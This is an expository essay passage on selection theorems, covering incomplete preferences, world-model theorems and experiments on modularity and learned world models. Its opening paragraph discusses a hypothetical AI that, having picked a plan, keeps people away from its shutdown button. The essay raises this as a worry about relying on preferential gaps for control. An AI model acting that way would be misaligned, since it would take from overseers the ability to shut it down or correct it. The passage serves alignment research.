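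A commenter objected that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had always preferred the result. An AI that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might then keep people away from the button. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans were acceptable beforehand. His reply is a good answer to the charge that gaps cause losses, but the commenter's worry seems reasonable for anyone relying on a gap to keep an AI under control.

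An agent with a preferential gap can avoid a sure loss if it plans ahead, but a committee that considers one trade at a time can miss gains that a contract would secure. Nobody has proved that evolution or training favours either kind of agent or would remove preferential gaps.

### Gambles between incomparable things

Philosophers have since found that incomplete preferences cause problems when chance is involved. Suppose the collector values the egg at 4 and the album at 0, the archivist values them the other way round, and both value a signed photograph at 1. A coin toss between the egg and the album is worth 2 on average to each member, so a committee that judges gambles by their averages prefers the toss to the photograph. But it prefers neither prize to the photograph, because the archivist objects to the egg and the collector objects to the album.

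*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, which says that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, this axiom conflicts with Independence. The paper favours keeping Negative Dominance and giving up Independence. Dropping completeness may therefore require giving up other parts of expected utility theory too.

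The contract between the collector and the archivist is less open to dispute because it only moves probability from A− to A. The argument for it relies on something closer to *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one should prefer a gamble that offers better chances of doing well by every standard. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines how this principle should apply when some outcomes are incomparable.

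### Reading values from what people do

Suppose a woman chooses the album over the egg one week, and the next week chooses the egg over the album plus a dollar. A method that assumes she has one utility function must treat one of these choices as a mistake or conclude that she values the two almost equally. Near-equal value would imply that adding slightly more money to the album would make her choose it reliably. But if she has a wide preferential gap between the two, even adding a hundred dollars might not do so.

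Economists have started to infer preferences from choices without assuming that those preferences are complete. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that two options are incomparable when their ranges overlap. Data on a population's choices then put bounds on these utilities instead of determining a single number. Under some conditions the data can also show that some people's preferences are incomplete. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) describe a similar difficulty in welfare economics, where several proposals for judging people's welfare from inconsistent choices produce only incomplete rankings.

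We also can't tell from choices alone why there is a gap. A committee is one way to represent the woman's behaviour, but her brain need not contain a collector and an archivist. She might lack information about the egg or not have had time to think, in which case an AI could help by telling her more or giving her time. If she really is torn, more information may not help. Wentworth guessed in 2019 that a complete scan of a human brain would show something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to a single one, and he offered this as a bet.

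If he is right, an AI that learns a person's values would have to learn several sets of values and how conflicts between them are resolved. It could not avoid this by completing the person's preferences for her. In the contract example, the coin gave the archivist's promise a 1/2 chance of taking effect, but both members would gain at any chance between 1/3 and 3/4. Their utilities do not determine which of these contracts is fair. An AI that chose one would be deciding how much the egg should count against the album, which the woman had not decided herself.

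## Theorems about knowledge: must a capable agent contain a world model?

Whatever an agent wants, it has to pursue it in a particular environment, so selection might limit what agents know more tightly than what they want. A *world model* is information inside an agent sufficient to predict how its environment responds to actions. Researchers have argued for decades about whether capable agents need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from just sensing and reacting. If he is right, a capable AI might contain nothing that people could compare with their own picture of the world. Several theorems suggest that capable agents do need a world model, although the earliest proves surprisingly little.

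### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, such as a governor that holds a watermill's gear at a set speed. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title. In the watermill, the state of the system, S, is the flow of the river, and the regulator's action, R, is how far the governor opens the gate. Together they determine the outcome, Z, which is the gear's speed. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, so the best governor makes the speed as predictable as possible.

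Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action, so R = h(S) for some function h. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

To see why it holds, suppose that at one particular flow the governor sometimes opens the gate wide and sometimes halfway, and that the two openings produce different speeds. If it used the opening that produces the more common speed a little more often, the distribution of speeds would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall, so the governor wasn't one of the best. A best governor can therefore vary the gate at a given flow only if every opening it uses produces the same speed. Since that variation doesn't affect the speed, the simplest best governor uses just one opening for each flow.

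Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that over 1,700 works had cited their paper by 2024, and that people still dispute whether the paper shows what its title claims.

However, "model" here means only a consistent response. If the gear's speed depended on the gate alone, a gate that had rusted half open would be an optimal regulator. Because its function h would give the same action for every flow, it would count as a model of the river. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state of the system directly, so it never has to infer anything. Low entropy requires only that the speed be steady, so a governor that kept the gear at a standstill would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that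 some equally successful regulators are not models even in their sense, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the original Good Regulator paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

The *internal model principle* is a narrower result from control engineering, which Francis and Wonham formalised for linear systems in 1976. Roughly, a controller that keeps cancelling a recurring disturbance, even when its machinery changes slightly, must contain something that reproduces the disturbance's pattern. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that both results rely on a definition of "internal model" so loose that it covers systems that use no model.

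### A regulator that doesn't yet know its job

Wentworth first made modest repairs to the Good Regulator Theorem. His regulator sees only some evidence X about the state S, and it maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts on the probabilities P(S | X) and ignores everything else about the evidence. But this still describes only what the regulator does. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out that the original theorem, Wentworth's repair and its own version all reveal nothing about the regulator's internal structure.

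In his main repair, the regulator has a limited memory and learns its goal only later. Suppose the miller's assistant reads several upstream gauges in the evening and leaves her a note. In the morning the miller gets an order that will pay off only if the water is high, and she uses the note to decide whether to accept it. How much does the note have to contain?

Say that one set of readings makes high water 60% likely and another makes it 70% likely. If the order is worth accepting only when high water is at least 65% likely, the two cases require opposite decisions, so the assistant has to write different notes. If an order like this might arrive for *any* two different probabilities, the note must determine the probability exactly. But two sets of readings that both imply 60% require the same decision whatever the order is, so the shortest note that is good enough is the same for both.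 That note is equivalent to the probability of high water, although the assistant could write it in any code.

In Wentworth's theorem, the stored information M is isomorphic to P(S | X), the regulator's beliefs about the state. The theorem requires that the regulator makes optimal decisions, that its information arrives in at least two stages, that it stores as little as possible in between, and that the later information can set enough different tasks to distinguish any two states of belief.

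The theorem falls well short of proving that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments, though one reader took it as close to a proof. It requires exact optimality and an exactly minimal memory, and it gives no estimate of what happens when either condition only nearly holds. It also assumes that the regulator stores what it has learned in a separate place. Finally, the note contains a belief about tomorrow's water but not a world model in the full sense, because it doesn't describe how the river would respond if somebody built a dam.

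### Changes to the environment reveal causes

Predicting the effect of a new dam is a causal problem. Suppose the miller decides which orders to accept from the reading on a single gauge upstream. If a vandal jams the gauge at "high", a miller who has learned only that high readings go with high water will keep accepting orders even when the water is low. If a landowner dams the river above the gauge, the reading and the water will both fall. A miller who does well after both changes must be acting as though the river moves the gauge and not the other way round.

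The same reasoning applies to indirect causes. An agent must know how the things that directly affect its utility do so, then what affects those things, and so on. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives this as the intuition behind a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's *regret* is how far its performance falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

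Here "has learned a model" means that someone could reconstruct the model from what the agent would do after each of many changes. Unlike the good regulator theorem, this result rules out the rusted gate, and unlike Wentworth's, it allows for imperfect agents. But it applies only to agents that can cope with a very wide range of changes. The intuitive argument also covers only what affects the agent's utility, so a miller who cares only about flour might know nothing about the fish.

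### Reading a probability from a choice

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, it arrives in state *s′* with a fixed probability, called a *transition probability*. Together, these probabilities are the world model they want to recover. In the original theorem, the agent always sees the true state and never acts at random.

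A goal consists of one or more sequences of steps, such as reaching one place and then doing something there. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot works near an icy ramp. Each time it tries to climb, it reaches the top with probability p and otherwise slides back. To find out what the robot "knows" about p, a researcher gives it an either-or goal:

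- press the left button first, then try the ramp 50 times and reach the top *at most* k times; or
- press the right button first, then try the ramp 50 times and reach the top *more than* k times.

Once it has pressed a button, the robot can only keep returning to the ramp and cannot change the odds that an attempt succeeds. Its first move is therefore a bet on how often the ramp works. If p is 0.3, the odds are as follows.

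| k | At most k climbs | More than k climbs | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 92% | Right |
| 13 | 33% | 67% | Right |
| 14 | 45% | 55% | Right |
| 15 | 57% | 43% | Left |
| 16 | 68% | 32% | Left |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | Left |

The researcher repeats the question for every k from 0 to 50. An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 15, so the researcher learns that the ramp's probability is 15/50, or 0.3, without ever watching the robot climb it.

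A much worse robot's choices give a nearly as precise estimate. With a failure rate of 50%, the robot may press the wrong button only when the wrong option is at least half as likely to succeed as the right one. In this example, that happens only at k = 14 and k = 15, so the robot first presses the left button at k = 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32.

The general guarantee is weaker than this, because it has to hold for every environment. If p is the true transition probability, the recovered value differs from it by at most

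√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt at the ramp uses two steps of the goal and the button uses one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With p = 0.3, the bound is about 0.065 for a failure rate of 1% and about 0.09 for 50%. At depth 10,001 and a failure rate of 1%, it falls to 0.0065. For any failure rate below 100%, the bound goes to zero as the depth grows, so an agent that can achieve very long goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails.

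The bound is less informative for rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 1%, the error could be as large as about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The bound therefore does not guarantee that such an agent can distinguish a rare accident from an impossible one.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of recorded random exploration and repeated the experiment ten times with new records. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. But the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. This is good evidence that the procedure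 can work even when agents fail at some goals, though the environment was very small.

Agents that care only about the next step, by contrast, can be competent without a world model, though they may still have one. To choose between two ramps for a single attempt, a robot only has to know which one is more likely to work, not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal one-step agent need not put any limits on a transition probability beyond the obvious ones, 0 and 1.

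### How much does the assumption give away?

A sceptic might object that the either-or goals amount to questions about probabilities, so the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove. This objection has some merit. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and testing each one at 51 thresholds takes about 100,000 goals. It is unsurprising that an agent that does well on all of these goals knows the probabilities.

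However, ordinary tasks also involve comparing courses of action. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to judge which is more likely to work. They expect that many other sets of tasks would be enough to prove the result. If so, an agent trained on fairly simple tasks might learn enough to achieve, in principle, any goal in the same environment.

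The theorem is also a weaker objection to Brooks than it first appears. It rules out a general agent that has learned nothing about how its world works, but it doesn't apply to a robot that only has to avoid walls, which could work by just sensing and reacting.

Combining the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to achieve new goals in the same one. Suppose the robot sees a warning light come on whenever a pump stops. It can plan well from the probabilities of what it will see next, without knowing whether the light stops the pump or the stopped pump turns on the light. Those probabilities are nearly always compatible with both explanations. The robot would need to know which is correct only if somebody might tamper with the light.

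### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

A robot that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin picks the better option half the time. Its chance of success is therefore always at least half of the best possible, even though its choices carry no information about the ramp. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies, but only for failure rates below 50%.

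The procedure is much the same, except that the researcher looks for the threshold at which the robot starts to press left more often than right. For N attempts, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For p = 0.3, 50 attempts and a failure rate of 1%, this is about 0.11, compared with 0.065 for an agent that doesn't randomise. As the failure rate approaches 50%, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

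Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals for agents that don't randomise. The original either-or goal contains a huge number of alternatives, because 15 successes can occur among 50 attempts in so many orders. His version contains only two, such as "press left, then reach the top on the next attempt" and "press right, then slide back on each of the next s attempts". A robot that knows p is 0.3 will bet on three slides in a row, which have a 34% chance, but not on four, which have a 24% chance. If the robot is optimal, we can infer from those two choices that p lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

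His other extension covers agents that can't fully observe the state. Oddly, the guarantee holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems to imply that a blind robot would have a model of a world it can't see.

Cifuentes explains that after pressing the button, the robot can wander at random. With no deadline, it will eventually attempt the ramp 50 times without realising it. It needs knowledge only for the first press, when it must somehow know p. The result therefore depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal while knowing nothing about the ramp. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed as well as success might make the theorem false. His result closes a loophole, but it explains little about how agents with limited senses learn.

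### From worst-case to average regret

Real agents fail badly at some tasks, as the agents in the simulation did. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret, and allows the agent to act at random. In his main theorem for fully observed environments, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

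t/√n + δ/c + a term of order 1/n

Here n is the number of attempts in each either-or goal, and δ is now the *average* regret over all the either-or goals. The constants t and c depend on where one draws the line between near-even bets and clear ones. If γ is the distance from 50% at which a bet counts as clear, then

c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √( (1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ) )

For γ = 0.25, a bet is clear if the better option has at least a 75% chance of success. An agent that takes the worse side of a 75–25 bet has a third of the chance of success it could have had, which is a regret of two-thirds, so c = 2/3. Low average regret therefore means that the agent seldom takes the wrong side of a clear bet, which gives the second term. Choosing badly on a near-even bet adds so little regret that low regret hardly limits what the agent does there. Near-even bets occur at thresholds near the expected number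 of successes, and their share of all thresholds shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This gives the first term, with t = 1.73.

With an average regret of 0.01, the bound works out as follows, leaving out the term of order 1/n.

| Attempts, n | From near-even bets | From regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

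Longer goals help at first, but the error can't be guaranteed to fall below 0.015 unless the agent's regret falls too.

These figures mean less in a large environment. If there are 100 states, the average transition probability is only 0.01, because the probabilities of an action's possible next states add up to 1. Most of the either-or goals then concern transitions that hardly ever happen, so "at most k times" is nearly always the right answer. An agent that knew nothing and always chose that answer would have an average regret of about 0.01. The theorem still holds for this agent, because estimating every probability as zero gives an average error of only 0.01, but nobody would say that the agent contains a model of its world. The guarantee means little unless average regret is small compared with 1 divided by the number of states. A worst-case limit would rule out this agent, because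 it fails badly on transitions that usually happen.

Nayebi also shows which causal questions can't be answered from an agent's choices. Suppose a lamp has two switches, A and B, and lights half the time whichever one someone presses. In one world, a hidden coin flip determines whether the lamp will light, and the switches make no difference. In the other, the coin flip determines which switch will work. If someone presses A and the lamp lights, pressing B instead would also have lit it in the first world, but not in the second. Yet the chance of light after pressing either switch is the same in both worlds, so even an optimal agent's choices would not reveal which world it was in.

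### Memory and modules

For agents that can't observe the full state, each of Nayebi's tests specifies a series of actions, and the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow. He also requires that some tests have a clear "yes" answer and others a clear "no", which rules out agents that always give the same answer.

A single bet of this kind reveals less than the ramp did, because an agent will bet on an event whether it thinks the event is 60% or 90% likely. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher can offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds. The miller's orders in Wentworth's theorem worked the same way, since each order had its own break-even point. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0225, so a typical error is no more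 than about 0.15.

The theorem about memory concerns histories that look the same at the end. Suppose the miller's assistant saw someone put a key in either the left or the right drawer, and both drawers are now shut. Opening the left drawer has a 75% chance of revealing the key if she saw it go in there, and a 25% chance if she saw it go into the right one. An assistant whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet the same way after both. However she bets, her regret averages at least one-third across the two.

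More generally, let q be how often a randomly chosen test exposes a pair of histories that the agent has merged, where one history calls for a clear "yes" and the other a clear "no". The agent's average regret is then at least qc/2. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, q can be at most 3%. This requires the agent to remember what matters for the tests, but it may forget anything that would change a near-even bet only slightly. (The figures here are worst cases for bets exactly 25 points from even, and clearer bets would cost a forgetful agent more.)

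If the tests come in separate groups, such as weather and machinery, low overall regret limits how much the agent can have merged in *each* group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The limit is looser for groups that are rarely tested. If only a tenth of the tests concern the weather, the 3% above becomes 30% for that group.

The result is weaker than the word "modularity" may suggest. The agent has to keep the distinctions that each group of tests requires, but it doesn't have to store them in separate places. A memory that mixed information about the weather and the machinery in one reversible code would also satisfy the theorem. So the result doesn't establish subclaim 1b, that natural abstractions come in discrete units.

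A related result covers cases where the right answer to the same test depends on a hidden regime, such as drought or flood. An agent with low regret must track the regime wherever a change of regime reverses a clear bet. Nayebi compares this kind of lasting internal variable to an emotion, but only in function, and he does not claim that the agent feels anything.

### When two memories must match

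Nayebi's last result is the most relevant to natural abstractions. Unlike the selection theorems that Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed, it implies a form of universality, though only under strict conditions.

If two agents' regret on the same tests shrinks to zero, their memories sort histories in the same way under two conditions. The tests must be able to expose every difference between histories that matters for a clear bet, and both memories must be *minimal*, meaning that they do not distinguish histories that call for the same clear bets. Each memory can then be computed from the other, so they differ only in their labels.

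The proof has two parts, much like the one for the miller's note. An agent with vanishing regret must distinguish histories that require different clear bets, because if it merged them it would lose some of those bets. A minimal agent makes no other distinctions. Together, these two facts leave only one way to sort the histories.

The result depends heavily on minimality, the condition that real agents seem least likely to meet. Suppose one assistant remembers only which drawer holds the key, while another also remembers what the person who put it there was wearing. Both can answer every question about the key, but the first can't reconstruct the second's memory. Storage and attention use up a brain's resources, which may push it toward minimality. A large neural network may have plenty of spare capacity, and low regret alone doesn't require it to discard anything.

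Sharing the same tests is also a demanding condition. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. A miller and a fisherman on the same river face different tests, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will remember the same things. To derive universality from the theorem, one would have to argue that nearly every mind faces much the same tests because of its environment. That is close to the informal argument for natural abstractions, in which noise wipes out most influences before they can matter to anybody. Nobody has yet combined the two arguments into one theorem.

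Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shares two limits with the theory of natural latents. It matches whole memories rather than the separate concepts inside them, and it does not account for how hard the translation might be to compute.

### Whose states, and whose goals?

A robot could run on an enormous table that lists the best first move for every possible goal. A researcher could recover the ramp's probability by comparing 51 of its entries, so the table contains a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues. But no entry represents the ramp, and the robot never calculates anything about it. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan.

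In practice, such a table would be impossibly large, since even the number of goals with only two alternatives grows exponentially with depth. A robot of reasonable size would have to work out its moves from something more compact, and a model of the ramp is an obvious candidate. This argument about compression is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorems on recovering transition probabilities. Wentworth's theorem comes closer because it limits memory directly. Otherwise, researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what they contain.

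The theorems on recovering transition probabilities also take the list of states as given. The researcher decides that "at the top of the ramp" is a state, then gives the robot a goal that refers to it. If the robot succeeds, its choices must carry information about the top of the ramp, even if its own concepts are nothing like the researcher's. That is somewhat encouraging for value learning, because an AI that could reliably achieve goals stated in human terms would need to contain the relevant information somewhere. But the theorems assume that someone has already stated the goal in a form that the AI interprets as people do, which is the hard part of the pointers problem for goals about friendship or fairness.

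These theorems also don't show what an agent wants. Their agents pursue any goal they are given, and two agents with opposite goals would both need to know how often the ramp works. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal, and their procedure uses a policy and a goal to recover the world model. They note that it can also recover an agent's *beliefs*, right or wrong, if the agent pursues its goals well as judged by its own model.

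In every version, the researcher has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. A robot that always pressed the left button because doing so served a different goal would behave exactly like one that believed the ramp never worked.

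## Experiments: do trained and evolved systems develop the predicted structures?

Researchers have looked inside evolved and trained networks for separate modules, models of the world, and planning, because good performance doesn't show how a system works internally. They mostly study small networks on artificial tasks, where they know in advance what each structure would look like.

### Why simulated evolution produces tangles

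A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. If a network stored a gear's speed in one part and its temperature in another, that would be evidence for subclaim 1b, that shared abstractions are discrete. If an agent stored its goal separately from its knowledge, engineers might be able to find and inspect the goal.

Living things contain many modules, from organs to the signalling pathways inside a cell, but simulated evolution usually produces non-modular solutions. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, these are far more numerous than modular solutions and usually perform better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to connect two modules that at least one connection nearly always improves fitness.

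In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve because environments change in ways that recombine the same subproblems. They evolved small networks to recognize objects, defined as certain pixel patterns, on a simulated retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. The networks were not modular when the goal was always to report whether both sides contained an object. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch. Kashtan and Alon suggested that the switching guides a population to a region of possible networks where good solutions to both goals lie close together.

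This effect has proved fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. In 2022, a team mentored by Wentworth hoped to turn it into a selection theorem. They argued that if a new goal requires changes to only one module, and that module holds a tenth of the network's parameters, selection has only a tenth as many dimensions to search. But when they tried to reproduce the retina experiment, they got non-modular networks under both fixed and switching goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection rule they tried. They chose parents by a simpler method than the original experiment used, and they had not yet attempted Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, on logic circuits.

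The team came to suspect a gap in their argument. A tangled network might need an even smaller change than a modular one to cope with a particular switch between goals, and repeating that switch selects for such tangled networks. They proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subproblems and never using a goal twice.

A reader tried a version of this with gradient descent, which trains modern networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to improve a score. The network received two handwritten digits side by side. In one condition its task was always to add them, and in the other it was to compute a weighted sum whose weights changed every ten passes through the data. In a fully modular network, replacing one digit should not affect the part that processes the other. The replacement disturbed the network's activity by 0.68 on the reader's measure with the fixed goal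 and by 0.55 with the changing one, a reduction of about a fifth. This evidence is weak because there were about four runs of each kind, the changing goal sometimes prevented the network from learning anything, and the reader was unhappy with the measure.

The theory also lacked a sound definition of a modular change in goals. The team counted a change as modular if some pair of networks could handle the two goals while differing in only one module. A commenter pointed out that large networks often need only a tenth of their parameters. Any two goals would qualify in that case, because the unused nine-tenths could stay the same.

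### A price on connections

Modules can also evolve under a constant goal if selection favours less wiring. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same retina and kept the goal at "left and right" for 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower summed squared length of connections, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

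They measured modularity with a score called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected in a random network. A network made of two equal halves would score 0.5 if no connections crossed between them, and 0.4 if a tenth did.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
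| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The comparison of adaptation speeds used only networks that had already mastered the first goal, so a worse start cannot explain why the less modular ones adapted more slowly. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including those with a lot of wiring and little modularity, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone does not favor modular networks. Among perfect networks with little wiring, modularity tended to increase as wiring decreased.

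A high Q can be misleading. In one control experiment, networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, a task that does not divide into left and right. A connection cost still raised modularity, though by less than on the original task. Modules can therefore reflect the connection cost as well as the structure of the environment, so researchers have to check that they match real parts of the task.

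### Modules under gradient descent

Gradient descent can produce a network without separate modules even when the task splits into independent parts. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. The natural solution has four separate channels, but the networks mixed the inputs in their early layers and unmixed them later. Adding random noise of a constant size to each neuron didn't change this. When the noise grew with the neuron's activity, as it does in real brains, the networks developed four separate channels.

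The type of noise affects whether a network will store speed and temperature separately or as two blends. Constant noise adds an error that depends only on the sizes of the outgoing connections, and switching to blends doesn't have to change their total. Noise that grows with activity adds more error when neurons are more active. Suppose, as a simplified case, that two signals are each on a tenth of the time and the variance of the noise equals a neuron's activity. With one neuron for each signal, the noise adds 0.2 units of error on average. With two equally weighted blends, it adds about 0.27. Under constant noise with a variance of 1, the error is 2 units either way.

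This fits Wentworth's conjecture that robustness, not just performance, pushes systems towards natural abstractions. It also narrows the conjecture, because robustness to the wrong kind of noise doesn't increase modularity. Qian and colleagues found that too much noise made the networks less accurate, and that the amount of training data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. That amount is manageable for four parts but would not be for hundreds.

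A direct penalty on the size of connections can have a similar effect if it drives many of them to zero. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five arithmetic rules at once, such as a + b, ab and a(a + b). They silenced one connection at a time to see which rules the network then performed worse on, then kept only the connections that mattered most for one rule. The reduced network could still follow that rule but did worse on the others.

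They also scored how far the influence of the important connections was concentrated on single rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. Some specialisation is unsurprising in that layer, because it feeds into outputs that they had already separated by rule. The first layer stayed much less specialised. A penalty that shrinks connections without eliminating them worked less well. This agrees with Qian and colleagues, who showed that constant noise amounts to a penalty of that kind. Shi and colleagues repeated the basic finding with logical rules, images of digits and a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They also rebuilt a(a + b) without retraining by connecting extracted parts along a new route.

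*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to agents that learn to move around simple environments by trial and error. As the penalty on connections rose, the agents developed one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. Raising the penalty much further made their performance collapse. These modules divide the agents' skills, and neither stores the goal.

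It is less clear how often modules appear without any such pressure. Evidence from brains can't settle this because every connection in a brain uses energy and materials, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper cites simple recurrent networks that were trained on many tasks and developed groups of neurons active on only one of them, and it claims that a modular organisation emerges in large language models too. However, specialisation by task does not show that each concept has a separate place in the network.

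Modularity is also hard to measure. Q counts connections, but two strong connections can cancel out and carry no information. One team that had reported modules in modern networks tried a different measure and found no more modularity than expected by chance. The 2022 team proposed forcing one part of a network to behave abnormally and measuring how much the rest responds, but at the time they had tested this only on a trivial example.

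### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence for learned world models comes from Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc can flip the opponent's discs, so a square may change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model to continue lists of moves with legal ones, giving it no other information about the game or its board.

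They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives the original error rates as 26.2% for a network with random parameters and 1.7% for the trained one, or about 17 wrong squares per board versus one. The comparison matters because a probe can learn to work out some of the board state itself. If it did equally well on an untrained network, its success would not be evidence that the network had learned to represent the board during training.

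These probes had to be non-linear, since linear ones, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity, did badly. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked. These labels are more convenient for a network that predicts moves for both players in turn, because the same rule decides what is legal whoever is playing. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other, so the theory of natural latents would treat them as the same. But researchers who looked only for a linear code for black and white would have missed the network's representation of the board.

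A probe may be able to read a board from the network even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether it does, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the network's internal activations that changed what the probe read on a chosen square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board or the real one. These changes altered the predictions, as Li and colleagues had found with a more complicated procedure. This result goes beyond the theorems about world models, which don't show that an agent uses the information it contains. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process as two steps, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to compute the legal moves.

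The finding extends to other network designs. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a simple probe could recover the board even from a single-layer network. The 2025 re-examination trained seven families of language model on the game, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and its authors consider their evidence for a learned board more direct than the original study's. However, all these networks learned from moves in the same game, and a board of 64 squares, each with three possible states, is an unusually tidy world.

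### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns and usually found a valid route to the destination. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

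Their tests checked whether the networks had learned a coherent map. A network with such a map should allow exactly the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction with the same destination. If the routes end at different junctions, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. The networks often failed these tests. The faults also mattered in practice, since closing just 1% of the streets cut the accuracy of one network's routes from nearly 100% to 67%.

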